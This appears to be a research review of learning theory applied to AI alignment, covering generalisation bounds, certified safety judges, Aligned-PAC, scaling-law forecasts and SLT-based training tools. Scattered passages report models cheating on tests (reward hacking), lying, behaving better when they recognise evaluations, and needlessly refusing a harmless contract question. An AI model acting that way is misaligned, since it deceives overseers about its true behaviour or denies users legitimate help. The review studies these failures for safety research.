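*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gave the first useful bounds for language models, including some with over 800 million parameters. It treated each document as one example, and because there are few documents compared with parameters, the models had to be extremely compressible. The model with the best bound produced ungrammatical text.

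In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) counted tokens instead of documents. This let them use Meta's LLaMA2 models with no change except rounding each weight to two bits. The table shows their limits on how often the model's top guess for the next token is wrong, using a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens. The last column approximates the size penalty using the square-root formula.

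| Model | Guaranteed limit on errors | Part due to the model's size |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 47.5% | 6 points |
| LLaMA2-13B | 47.9% | 9 points |
| LLaMA2-70B | 58.3% | 20 points |
| Random guessing | 99.99% | – |

The largest model fits the data better than the smallest, but it has the weakest guarantee because its description is ten times as long.

Tokens in a document are not independent, so the guarantee had to be limited to contexts that occurred in the dataset. If someone drew a new next token for each of those contexts, the model would predict it with at most the stated error. The guarantee does not cover new contexts, as Lotfi and colleagues state explicitly, and almost every conversation with a chatbot is a new context. They argue that the error on redrawn tokens is still informative, because many different tokens could follow most contexts, and an estimate of it closely tracked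 GPT-2 models' performance on other tasks.

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, tightened the token-level bound for Pythia models. In their typical example, the training loss is about 2 nats per token (the unit of a natural-log loss), and the bound adds another 1.8. Uniform guessing would give a loss of about 11. Part of the added amount shrinks in larger models, which lose less accuracy when their weights are rounded. The largest term stays the same if every weight takes a fixed number of bits, but Finzi and colleagues argue from the models' loss curves that it should shrink too, because the information a model absorbs grows more slowly than its dataset. They acknowledge that their bound covers only token-by-token prediction and does not yet guarantee good behaviour over whole sequences.

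### Guarantees for fine-tuned models

The newest bounds avoid most of the penalty for model size by treating the original model as fixed, so only the fine-tuning update counts towards the KL divergence. That update can be tiny.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, applied this to a four-billion-parameter model trained with rewards that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests. They first trained a large update by ordinary reinforcement learning. They then trained a much smaller update to imitate the result, and rounded each number in the small update to one of five levels. The bound does not depend on how they found the small update, so training the large one first does not loosen it.

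Across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the original model's and 6 to 11 points below the fine-tuned model's measured accuracy. In three of the four subjects, the size penalty was 7 to 8 points, which implies an update of less than a kilobyte, given about half a million training problems in each. The small update kept only 84 to 97 per cent of the large one's accuracy. Directly fine-tuning the model with LoRA, the standard method for training a compact update, gave only vacuous bounds.

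Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, come closest to an alignment use. They certify safety judges, which are models that flag another model's unsafe answers. They fine-tuned five judges, with up to eight billion parameters, on four safety datasets. Their most compact method stores one or a few numbers per layer and one scale shared by all layers. In its smallest form, the update to an eight-billion-parameter judge takes 80 bits, whereas LoRA updates took between 0.8 million and 28 million bits on the largest dataset. The compact method gave the tightest guarantee in all 40 combinations of model, dataset and loss, while standard LoRA's guarantees were all vacuous.

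With an 80-bit update, the square-root formula gives a gap of about 21 percentage points for the smallest dataset (792 examples) and about 1 point for the largest (300,567). Lamb and colleagues use a somewhat tighter formula, which guarantees that the judges misclassify at most 17 to 23 per cent of answers on the largest dataset. Most of that error already occurs on the training data, so better mathematics would hardly reduce it. The compact judges' test error was also 2 to 7 points higher than that of the LoRA versions.

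The proof requires the original judge to be independent of the data used for the certificate. This is hard to confirm for public safety datasets, because the judge may already have been trained on them.

A developer can get a stronger guarantee more easily by holding back some data. Testing a finished judge on 792 fresh examples limits the gap to about 4 points at the same confidence, however large the judge is. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) notes that the best bounds for neural networks are much weaker than estimates from a held-out test set. PAC-Bayes, however, lets a developer use the same examples for both training and certification, which matters when labels are scarce.

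### Can any complexity measure predict test error?

A measure of complexity could be useful even when the bound derived from it was vacuous, provided it correctly ranked networks by how well they generalised. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2020), Yiding Jiang and colleagues tested more than 40 measures on more than 10,000 convolutional image networks. They varied settings such as width, depth and learning rate, and checked whether networks with a lower value of each measure generalised better. Measures of flatness, including some from PAC-Bayes, did best. Several measures based on the size of the weights did badly, and some ranked the networks the wrong way round.

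Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and colleagues objected in the same year that averages over so many networks can hide failures. A measure that explains generalisation should work whichever setting the experimenter changes. They scored each measure by its worst result over many such changes, and by that standard no existing measure did better than chance.

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proves that when a model is large relative to its data, no bound calculated from only the training set and the trained model can be close to the true test error for every learning algorithm and every source of data. If the training set has at most half as many examples as the model's VC dimension, any such estimate of the test error is off by about an eighth or more in a large share of cases.

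Two sources of data could happen to produce the same training set, and therefore the same trained network, even if the network's answers on all other inputs are right for one source and many are wrong for the other. The bound is calculated from the same information in both cases, so it gives the same number, which can't be close to both test errors. The same limit applies to λ if it is calculated from the trained weights and the training data.

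Knowing the algorithm helps only to a degree. For an algorithm that ignores the data and always returns the same function, the training error is an excellent estimate of the test error. But Gastpar and colleagues prove that if an algorithm can learn certain rich families of functions, no bound on its test error is tight for every source of data. They conclude that tight bounds need assumptions about the data or about particular combinations of data and algorithm. A measure could still work well for networks trained by gradient descent on natural text, but its users would have to show this by experiment, and repeat the experiment whenever the data or the training method changed substantially.

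### What a guarantee on average error leaves out

Even a perfectly tight bound would apply only to new examples from the training distribution. In the reward-model example, it would certify both the length rule and the correctness rule, and the length rule would get the better guarantee if it had the shorter description.

Lamb and colleagues acknowledge that their certificates no longer apply if the monitored model, its system prompt, its decoding settings or the mix of user requests changes. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee no longer applies if the subject matter changes, unless the developer has labelled examples from the new subject. Using those examples removes the compression penalty, but the guarantee is then an ordinary test result.

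The bounds also limit an average, to which a rare disaster contributes almost nothing. Suppose an assistant does something catastrophic in one request out of a million. That adds 0.000001 to its average error, yet at 100 million requests a day it means about 100 catastrophes daily. To rule out a failure rate above one in a million with 95 per cent confidence, a developer needs N independent trials without a failure, where

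(1 − 0.000001)^N ≤ 0.05

This gives an N of about 3 million. The trials have to resemble real use, and someone has to recognise every failure. A certificate from training data is harder to get. Even for an 80-bit update that makes no training errors, Lamb and colleagues' formula would require about 75 million examples.

Running more trials does not help if the dangerous inputs are never sampled, as could happen with a deceptive model. Attackers also search for failures deliberately. In its learning-theory agenda, UK AISI argues that guarantees about average behaviour provide little assurance if an attacker can force a model into rare, unsafe states. It asks whether theory could instead put an upper limit on the harm a system's mistakes could cause, given assumptions about the attacker's power.

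### Aligned-PAC: sampling requirements as well as examples

In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (October 2026) proposed a framework called Aligned-PAC, which extends learning theory to cover generalisation to new requirements as well as new examples. They argue that nobody can write a single loss function that captures an intention such as "drive safely and comfortably", but that people can write many specific requirements, each covering one aspect of it.

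Their main example is a car that learns by imitating human drivers. Suppose model A's loss is 0.01 lower than model B's on ordinary roads but 10 higher in hazards, which occur in one situation out of 10,000. A's average loss is about 0.009 lower, so training to minimise average loss selects A, the more dangerous model.

In Aligned-PAC, each requirement is a proxy with three parts: a loss function, a distribution of examples and a threshold for acceptable loss. For a self-driving car, one proxy could measure imitation on ordinary roads and another could measure collisions on a set containing only hazards. For a reward model, one could test short correct answers and another could test flattery. The aim is to minimise the probability that the model violates a proxy drawn from a distribution T. Once the model meets a threshold, doing better on that proxy doesn't lower this probability, so good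 driving on ordinary roads can't compensate for collisions.

Researchers in constrained learning already train models to satisfy several thresholds at once. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua add the question of whether a model that satisfies the proxies used in training will also satisfy proxies that were not used in training.

For a finished model, they show how to check this. The developer draws fresh proxies from T, tests the model on k fresh examples of each, and accepts it only if its average loss is within the threshold every time. Suppose the developer wants 95 per cent confidence of rejecting any model that exceeds the threshold by more than γ on more than a share ε of all proxies. It is enough to use

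- k = ln 2 / (2γ²) examples per proxy
- 2 ln(20) / ε proxies

rounded up. With losses between 0 and 1, γ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, that means 600 proxies with 139 examples each, or 83,400 examples in total. This is feasible if software can generate the proxies. For ε of one in a million, the developer would need about 6 million different proxies. A model also needs some slack, because one that only just meets its thresholds will often fail by chance.

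Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also define a mis-alignment gap, the difference between a model's average squared violation on all proxies and on the training proxies. With their simplest method, estimating the gap to within 0.05 at 95 per cent confidence takes about 14,000 fresh proxies and 560,000 examples. Because violations are squared, a model that meets every training threshold but misses every other threshold by 0.2 has a gap of only about 0.04, so the estimate might not distinguish it from a model with no gap. A more efficient method needs fewer examples, but Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that the number of fresh proxies must in general grow as 1/ε², where ε is now the precision of the estimate. This holds even if the model's exact loss on each proxy is known, so more examples of the same requirements can't replace new requirements.

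They also give a training method, proxy-boosting, which repeatedly trains a model on a weighted mix of the proxies and then increases the weight of the proxies the model violates most. The result satisfies every training proxy under two assumptions. Some model must satisfy practically all proxies in T by a margin, and each round must produce a model close to the best possible for its mix of proxies.

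The guaranteed version needs far too much computation for large models. With 100 training proxies and a margin of 0.1 after allowing for imperfect training, the theorem requires about 24,000 rounds, each producing a trained model. The final system picks one of these models at random for each task. Only the average over the collection has to meet the thresholds, so individual models may violate them.

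Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open the central question for alignment, which is how many training proxies a learner needs before it also satisfies unseen ones. If the set of candidate models is limited and their exact losses are known, the number of proxies can replace n in a bound like the one above. An 80-bit update that satisfies 1,000 training proxies would then violate at most about 18 per cent of all proxies. For a large network with no such short description, the bound would be as vacuous as the old ones.

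The validation results assume little about the unobserved proxies except that they are drawn independently from the same distribution T as the fresh ones. This moves the distribution-shift problem to the distribution of proxies. Someone has to construct T, and a requirement that nobody thought of has no weight in it. Many near-duplicate requirements could also make T look broader than it is. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could propose requirements and look for missing ones, but they warn that it could share blind spots with the model it is testing. Each proxy also measures an average, so a rare catastrophe still goes undetected unless one of the proxies concentrates on the situations where it happens.

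## Theories that have predicted training results in advance

Generalisation bounds have to hold for every source of data, which is one reason they are loose. Researchers in another branch of theory give up this guarantee and try to calculate what a typical training run will do. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) brings together results from this branch and proposes calling it "learning mechanics". Some of these results are forecasts that researchers could calculate before training the network.

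### The order in which a linear network learns

Training is complicated even in deep linear networks, on which Lau and colleagues checked their estimates of λ, because the layers multiply one another. Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli published exact solutions for this training in 2014. They started from the table of correlations between inputs and desired outputs. Like the susceptibility table in patterning, this table splits into modes. Each mode pairs a pattern of inputs with a pattern of outputs and has a strength s.

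If the inputs are uncorrelated, the steps are very small and the starting weights are small and suitably aligned, the network learns each mode independently. With two layers, the learned amount p of a mode follows

dp/dt = 2p(s − p)

This is the equation of the two-weight network discussed earlier, with s in place of 1. A mode that starts at p₀ reaches half its final size at time

t = ln(s/p₀ − 1) / 2s

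With p₀ at one millionth, a mode of strength 2 reaches that point at time 3.6, one of strength 1 at 6.9 and one of strength ½ at 13.1. The data therefore determine both the order in which the modes are learned and when each is learned, and simulated training runs match the calculated curves. Networks with nonlinear layers also tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones, but they match the theory only qualitatively.

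In a linear model, theory can forecast behaviour under distribution shift. Suppose a linear reward model compares two answers using their differences in length and correctness. In training, the longer answer is always the correct one, by 2 units of length and 1 unit of correctness. Each gradient step is proportional to the inputs, so training from small weights leaves the two weights in the ratio 2 to 1. If the differences stay the same size but the longer answer is now wrong, the model still scores it higher, by an amount proportional to (2 × 2) − (1 × 1) = 3. If the two differences were equally large, both in training and afterwards, the answers would tie.

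This forecast is easy because the inputs already include length and correctness. A real reward model receives text and has to form its own internal measure of each, and the linear theory does not describe how it does this.

### Very wide networks as kernel methods

Training also becomes solvable when a network is extremely wide. With the usual starting weights, widening a network makes each weight move less during training. At infinite width the weights hardly move at all, though their tiny movements still add up to a large change in the output. The output f then depends on the weights almost linearly, and a training step on example x′ changes the answer to x in proportion to

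K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

where ∇f(x) is the list of slopes of the output with respect to the weights. K is the neural tangent kernel. Because the weights hardly move, K keeps the value it had before training. For squared-error loss and small steps, researchers can use it to calculate the finished network's answer to any input, including inputs unlike the training data.

The kernel also determines how much data the network needs. It has its own set of patterns, each with an eigenvalue μ. In a version of the theory that Jamie Simon and others published in 2023, the network learns on average a share μ/(μ + κ) of each pattern, where κ is a threshold that falls as the training set grows. The network learns 91 per cent of a pattern whose eigenvalue is ten times κ, and 9 per cent of one whose eigenvalue is a tenth of κ. Adding up the contributions from all the patterns gives the expected test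 error for a training set of any size. These predictions match real networks that stay close to this linear regime.

Most useful networks leave that regime because they learn features, which are internal signals that respond to relevant properties of the input. Simon and colleagues repeated an experiment in which a network with 200 hidden neurons learns to imitate one with three. When they multiplied the network's output by 0.1, its weights grew and clustered around the directions of the three target neurons. The weights barely moved when they multiplied the output by 30, although the loss still fell. Kernel theory describes only the second result, even though the architecture and task were the same in both cases.

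Kernel theory often overestimates how much data a feature-learning network needs. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) expect the theory to offer little guidance for language models. They point out that kernel methods fail to learn even simple artificial grammars.

Fine-tuning, when developers teach models much of the behaviour they want, may be an exception. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that language models stay nearly linear during this stage. Nadaf relied on a similar approximation when using the first training step to forecast misaligned answers.

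### Tuning a small model to train a large one

Developers have to choose a learning rate before a training run, and trying several on a large model is expensive. In 2021, Greg Yang and Edward Hu worked out how the learning rates and the sizes of the starting weights should change with a network's width.

The scaling of the last layer affects whether a wide network learns features. Suppose 10,000 neurons feed one output. At the start of training, their contributions are random and largely cancel, so their sum is about √10,000 = 100 times a typical contribution. The usual practice is to scale the last layer by 1/100, which gives the output a normal size. But training moves the neurons in a coordinated way, so their changes add up to 10,000 times the typical change. With the usual scaling, each neuron therefore has to change by only 0.01 to change the output by 1, and this change shrinks as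 the network gets wider. If the last layer is instead scaled by 1/10,000, each neuron has to change by about 1, so the network learns features at any width.

Yang and Hu showed that every scaling that avoids both exploding and trivial training leads to one of these two limits, in which features either stay frozen or develop. They named the scaling that lets features develop the Maximal Update Parametrisation, or μP. In 2022, Yang and colleagues reported that the best learning rate for transformers fell as the models got wider under the usual scaling, but hardly changed under μP. They also tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used its settings for one with 6.7 billion. They reported that the larger model beat the published results for the GPT-3 model of that size, and that the tuning used 7 per cent as much compute as the training run.

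This method is a working tool derived from theory. Its proof is for infinitely wide networks, and Simon and colleagues acknowledge that it does not fully explain why the method works so well at practical widths. But a developer can check the method with little compute by tuning a few small models of different widths and seeing whether the best setting stays the same. Patterning's data weights also carried over between Gemma models of different sizes, but there is no comparable calculation showing when they should.

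The learning rate also affects which solution the network reaches. In a quadratic valley with curvature h, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηh, so the steps diverge once h exceeds 2/η. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that full-batch training typically raises the largest curvature to this limit and then keeps it there. Theorists explained the effect only afterwards, but they can now predict much of the training path by modelling it as continuous gradient descent with a penalty on curvature. Cohen's finding fits Lau and colleagues' result that image classifiers trained at higher learning rates had lower estimates of λ.

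### The geometry of a transformer's internal states

Computational mechanics, a theory of prediction with roots in physics, describes what a good predictor has to keep track of. Suppose a hidden source is in state A or state B. It emits a 1 with probability 0.9 in state A and 0.1 in state B, and after each symbol it switches state with probability 0.2. An observer who starts with even odds and sees a 1 should assign a probability of 0.9 to the source having been in state A. Because the source may then have switched, the probability that it is now in state A is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. Every history of symbols leads to a probability like this, which contains everything in the history that helps predict later symbols.

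When a source has three hidden states, the observer's probabilities correspond to a point in a triangle. For some sources, the points for all possible histories form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Adam Shai and colleagues (2024) calculated the fractal for one of these sources, then trained a small transformer to predict the source's next symbol without giving it the hidden states. A linear map from the transformer's internal activity to the triangle reproduced the fractal, and the pattern became clearer as training went on.

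With another source, some histories led to the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for later ones. The network's activity distinguished between these histories too, although its loss depended only on the next symbol. The researchers had to fit the linear map after training, but the map has far fewer parameters than points to place, so the close fit is unlikely to be due to chance.

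This forecast is more relevant to alignment than a forecast of loss or learning speed, because it concerns what the network represents. But it requires a complete description of the source, and nobody has one for human writing. Simon and colleagues list a theory of natural data among the field's open problems. Even a correct forecast would not show how the model uses what it represents. For example, a model could represent whether it is being tested and still behave the same way in both cases.

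### Forecasting average loss

Developers already rely on one kind of forecast for their largest training runs. A scaling law describes how the loss on held-back text falls with the amount of compute C:

L(C) = L∞ + A C^(−α)

Here L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, and researchers fit all three constants to smaller pilot runs. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, explain that uncertainty in the exponent α matters more the further the curve extends beyond the pilot runs. If α is off by 0.01, the forecast of the excess loss (the part above L∞) is wrong by about 2 per cent after a tenfold extrapolation and 7 per cent after a thousandfold one. A change in the data or the optimiser can also alter the curve.

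OpenAI used the method to forecast GPT-4's final loss shortly after the training run began. According to its 2023 technical report, the forecast was accurate, even though the curve was fitted to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's pass rate on part of a set of programming problems. Other abilities were harder to predict. Results on one reasoning task had got worse as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

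### Two explanations of the exponent

A fitted exponent can be used to forecast the loss, but it doesn't explain it. Cagnetta and colleagues derive the exponent for training data from how fast two quantities shrink in the text. The correlation between two tokens falls as n^(−β), where n is the distance between them, and the avoidable uncertainty about the next token falls as n^(−γ), where n is the length of the context.

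With P training tokens, random sampling noise in the correlations is about 1/√P. The model can use context only up to the distance n* where the correlation is as weak as the noise, so n* grows as P^(1/(2β)). If the model quickly learns to make good use of the context within that distance, the excess loss falls as

(n*)^(−γ) = P^(−γ/(2β))

For TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories, Cagnetta and colleagues measured β = 0.88 and γ = 0.325, which give a predicted exponent of 0.185. With ten times as much data, the usable context should become 3.7 times as long and the excess loss should fall by 35 per cent. For Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141. Both predicted exponents agreed with the loss of transformers trained from scratch, within measurement uncertainty.

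The result is impressive because the formula has no constants fitted to the curve it predicts. However, the researchers had to estimate γ from models they had already trained, so the formula does not make its forecast from raw text alone. The estimate was consistent across several architectures, so a developer could perhaps measure γ with one type of model and use it for another. The tests covered usable contexts of only a few tens of tokens, whereas current models can take in more than 100,000.

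In *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) use the mathematics of the output layer to derive a different exponent. Their variable b measures how sharply the model separates likely tokens from unlikely ones. When the correct next token is nearly certain, the model needs a large b. As b grows, the remaining loss becomes proportional to 1/b, and its slope with respect to b becomes proportional to 1/b². Gradient descent then raises b at a rate proportional to 1/b², so b³ grows in proportion to training time t, and the loss falls as t^(−1/3). In a one-layer network, the loss followed this law when the target probabilities were concentrated on a few outputs, but fell much faster when they were spread out.

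Liu and Gore argue in *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) that this exponent holds for language models in general, and that changing the data or architecture affects only the coefficients. When they let the exponent vary for four Pythia models, the fitted values ranged from 0.31 to 0.37. If each training step uses new text, the same exponent applies to the amount of data.

| Source of the exponent | Exponent for data | Data needed to halve the excess loss |
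|---|---|---|
| Statistics of TinyStories | 0.185 | 42 times as much |
| Statistics of Wikipedia articles | 0.141 | 136 times as much |
| Output layer, for any text | 1/3 | 8 times as much |

Liu and Gore suggest that the text statistics determine the exponent early in training and the output layer determines it later. This is plausible, but they fitted their formula to runs that had already finished, and they call their proposal a hypothesis that needs further verification.

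The two accounts also have different implications for how long to train on the same text. Liu and Gore think that with enough good data, more training steps may keep lowering the loss. In Cagnetta and colleagues' account, repeating the text does not reduce the sampling noise, so it cannot make more distant context usable. Researchers could test this by recording both predictions and then training for longer on a fixed dataset.

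### Sudden changes beneath a smooth curve

A model's overall loss can fall smoothly even if the model learns each prediction abruptly. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) followed the loss on individual tokens through more than 110 training runs, with models of up to six billion parameters. The loss on a typical token stayed level, dropped over a short interval and levelled off again. When they trained the same model from different random starts, a given token's loss dropped at about the same time in each run.

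The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to each token's loss and recorded the midpoint of its drop as the learning time. Many tokens had early learning times and progressively fewer had late ones, roughly following a power law. Adding up the drops reproduced the slope of the average loss. Because the learning times came from the same runs whose loss was reconstructed, this explains the smooth average loss curve but does not forecast it.

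The researchers also used learning times to change later training. They measured these times with a small reference model, then gave more weight to text whose tokens the model typically learns between steps 2,000 and 3,800. Training on this mixture from step 2,000 lowered the validation loss 11 per cent faster than training on the original mixture. As with patterning, they needed a trained model before they could choose how to weight the text.

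Stepwise learning makes particular abilities harder to forecast than average loss. Suppose one token in 100,000 depends on a certain ability, and its loss drops from 5 to 0.1 when the model acquires it. The average loss falls by only about 0.00005, which is too little to notice, so even a perfect forecast of the average would not show when the ability will appear.

An ability can also seem to appear suddenly because of how people score it. If a task requires 20 correct tokens in a row and the model gets each one right with probability 0.90, it succeeds 12 per cent of the time. At 0.95 the success rate is 36 per cent, and at 0.99 it is 82 per cent. Zhao and Ren likewise attribute some apparent jumps to nonlinear scoring. In such cases, a developer can forecast the steady improvement in per-token accuracy and calculate the success rate from it. This does not help if the model learns the crucial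 token suddenly.

Weights are also hard to predict. In *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics*, Wang, Tang and Qi (2026) tested whether the recent movement of a network's weights predicts their next movement. In the large weight matrices it mostly did not, except in small groups of weights whose membership changed over time. Forecasts of average loss succeed without tracking individual weights, just as the gas laws predict pressure without tracking individual molecules.

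### From loss to honesty

Simon and colleagues take these results as evidence that a scientific theory of deep learning is emerging. They admit that theory plays little part in everyday practice and that no existing framework reliably predicts scaling exponents in realistic settings. They reply to sceptics that experiments on neural networks are unusually cheap and precise, and that a theory of one component can be useful long before anyone can explain a whole language model. μP supports the second point. Simon and colleagues regard SLT as another route to such a theory.

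*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is less optimistic. It accepts that parts of deep learning rest on sound theory, but says it is often unclear whether a behaviour comes from single neurons, interactions between layers, the optimiser or the data. It also says that the success of scaling has reduced the need for explanations. Both papers could be right, since a theory can predict the loss accurately without explaining what causes any particular behaviour.

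In each successful forecast, researchers had defined the predicted quantity numerically before training, and the theory left few constants to adjust afterwards. The forecasts were also easy to test, because anyone who trains a network can measure its loss or compare learning rates.

Length bias in a reward model meets some of these conditions. Researchers can measure it quickly as the gap between the model's Easy and Hard scores on RM-Bench, but they don't have a formula that predicts the gap from the preference data and the original model before training. If someone proposed one, researchers could fit its constants on small reward models and test it on larger ones, much as Yang and colleagues did with the learning rate.

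Theories are much further from predicting a model's honesty or goals. Simon and colleagues describe their theory, learning mechanics, as the physics of deep learning and mechanistic interpretability as its biology. They place a model's capabilities, personality and goals at a third level, psychology, which is the farthest from learning mechanics. Concepts with a human meaning are hard to put into equations. As they point out, nobody can write a formula that tells dogs from cats by their pixels. A theory that forecasts honesty would first need a measure of honesty that still works when a model is trying to deceive the people measuring it.

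## What a practical tool would have to assume

A tool built on SLT would depend on the two assumptions discussed earlier, that gradient descent ends roughly where the Bayesian posterior is concentrated and that the sampler stays close to the trained network. Five more assumptions concern the circumstances in which a developer would use the tool, and most of these also apply to the rival theories.

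### Someone can specify and measure the fault

Patterning needs a number to raise or lower, and RM-Bench supplied one for length bias. A theory of learning can describe how training changes a model, but it can't determine what the model ought to do. Resolution accepts this limit, and wrote in its launch post that SLT might provide "the knobs", the points at which to intervene in training, but not the settings. It hopes to get the settings from scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people judge work too difficult to judge alone.

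Many faults are already measurable. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used public benchmarks for ten of them, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking, and had AI agents search for training methods that reduce each one. When the agents optimised for a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. The main experiments used three to five benchmarks per fault and scored each method by the geometric mean of its improvements. This score falls to zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so a method can't do well by exploiting one weak test. Patterning may also need several benchmarks, because Wang and colleagues took all their patterning targets from RM-Bench, and their most detailed target lowered accuracy on a second benchmark.

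A measure can also stop working because a program is trained to score well on it. Geoffrey Irving gave an example from the board game Go in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. A program that trains for long enough against one weak opponent learns moves that beat only that opponent, and then loses badly to strong players. Its win rate against the weak opponent stops being a reasonable measure of its skill.

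The assumption fails completely when nobody can judge the behaviour. Irving described experiments that Beth Barnes ran at OpenAI, in which two people debated the answer to a physics problem in front of a judge who didn't know it. Dishonest debaters could win with a long, false argument whose flaw neither side could find. A tool that used such a judge's verdicts to steer a model would make these arguments more common. Irving knows of no good solution.

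### Conditions in use resemble the measured ones

Susceptibilities are accurate only for small changes to the training data, and for large ones even the direction of the effect can be wrong. Suppose that giving one kind of data extra weight h changes a test loss by

−2h + 5h²

A susceptibility measures only the slope at h = 0, which is −2. For h = 0.4, it predicts that the loss falls by 0.8, but the loss is unchanged, and beyond that point it rises. Debiasing the reward model also went far beyond small changes, and only retraining could show that it worked.

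New kinds of input are a harder problem. If programming questions make up a larger share of users' requests than of the training data, the theory can represent the shift by reweighting the data. But reweighting existing examples can't add a kind of input that never appeared among them.

Irving's example is Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot from around 2022. Its developers trained it mostly on factual questions, and it was fairly good at avoiding racist answers. When they also trained it on poetry, its factual answers stayed acceptable, but it readily wrote racist poems. The interviewer suggested that a more capable model would not make this mistake. Irving agreed that generalisation may improve with capability, but said that a current Claude model had just refused his question about a rental contract as if it were a cyberattack.

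Running the λ estimator on data from actual use would not remove the difficulty. As Elliott and colleagues note, the estimate is meaningful only near a local minimum, and a network is unlikely to be at a minimum of the loss on inputs it has never trained on.

Daniel Murfet set out a more ambitious plan in the 2024 AXRP podcast episode *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. He started from the alignment researcher Nate Soares's concern that capabilities may generalise further than alignment. Some patterns, such as arithmetic, explain many observations, and training may embed them more deeply than the behaviour that developers add by fine-tuning. If only the deeper patterns survive a large shift in the data, the model stays capable but loses its good behaviour. Murfet wanted to find geometric quantities, alongside λ, that measure how robust each structure in a network is to such shifts.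 Susceptibilities are a step in this direction, but they measure the response to small shifts rather than the large ones at issue here.

### Results on small models carry over to frontier models

The evidence on scale has improved since that interview. Murfet said his group had seen stages of learning in language models with about three million parameters, but that it was unclear whether SLT's phase transitions mattered in very large ones. Wang and colleagues have since debiased a reward model 3,000 times as large, and the same data weights also worked on a model with 27 billion parameters. This supports patterning as a method but doesn't show that phase transitions occur at that scale.

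Researchers still have no rule for adjusting the sampling settings to the size of the model. Ji and colleagues calibrated their sampler on single attention heads at one checkpoint, then scaled the settings by hand for larger parts of the network. From one head to the full model, they cut the step size fivefold and increased the pull towards the trained weights about eightfold. μP, by contrast, specifies how the learning rate should change with width. Without a similar rule for sampling, a difference between the estimates for a small and a large model might come from the sampling settings.

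The largest gap is in reinforcement learning. The SLT experiment on agents used a simulated mouse on a small grid, and the reward model in the patterning experiment learned from a fixed set of comparisons. Frontier agents go through long reinforcement learning on many tasks, which could undo an earlier correction. Chen, Wen and Kirchner did not test whether their improvements survive such training, which they list as a limitation.

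In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, recalls worrying about early models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on software tests, and OpenAI's o3 often lied. Later models scored much better on Anthropic's audits, even as developers used more reinforcement learning. Irving points out that companies have tried hard to remove reward hacking and still release models that do it. Leike and Irving can both be right, because developers can make a fault rarer without understanding its cause.

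Resolution can't close this gap alone. The plans it described when it announced its grant include small and medium-scale experiments but no large training runs. Evidence from frontier models would have to come from the companies that train them.

### The user has access and can pay

A developer needs a model's weights and training examples to calculate susceptibilities, and also needs its checkpoints to follow its development. A company has all of these for its own models, but outsiders usually don't. Resolution expects some frontier models to stay restricted for long periods after they are developed, and thinks companies may refuse to share them with independent groups that lack strong security. It gives the cost of that security as one reason for building a large organisation. Without the same access, a regulator or outside auditor could not check a company's forecast about its own model.

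Sampling is also expensive. Baker and colleagues estimated that sampling one checkpoint of a 1.4-billion-parameter model would cost about $5,000. If the cost rises in proportion to size, one checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model would cost about $3.6 million, and 100 checkpoints about $360 million. The true figure could be lower, because a model 3.4 times as large cost only 2.5 times as much in their estimates. A developer could also measure a small model and reuse the result, as Wang and colleagues did.

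Such a tool has to beat methods that use less compute. The agents in Chen, Wen and Kirchner's study trained each candidate for about 30 minutes on one GPU and tried roughly 150 candidates per fault, or about 75 GPU-hours. Running five agents for the maximum of 48 hours would add about $960. Wang and colleagues spent about 2,000 GPU-hours on susceptibilities before retraining anything. Their model was larger than most of the agents' models, and the faults were different, so this comparison gives only a rough idea of the gap.

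### The model behaves in tests as it does in use

Evaluation awareness is a model's tendency to recognise that someone is testing it. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20 per cent of relevant cases in use but in only 2 per cent of cases that it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80 per cent of tests, the measured rate is

0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 20% = 5.6%

Suppose retraining makes the model recognise 95 per cent of tests and changes nothing else. The measured rate falls to 2.9 per cent, so the fault appears to have halved, but the rate in use stays at 20 per cent. Patterning could cause this by accident if its target were a test score and some of the training data helped the model recognise tests. Measuring weights instead of answers does not avoid the problem, because λ estimates and susceptibilities still depend on the model's losses on inputs the researchers chose.

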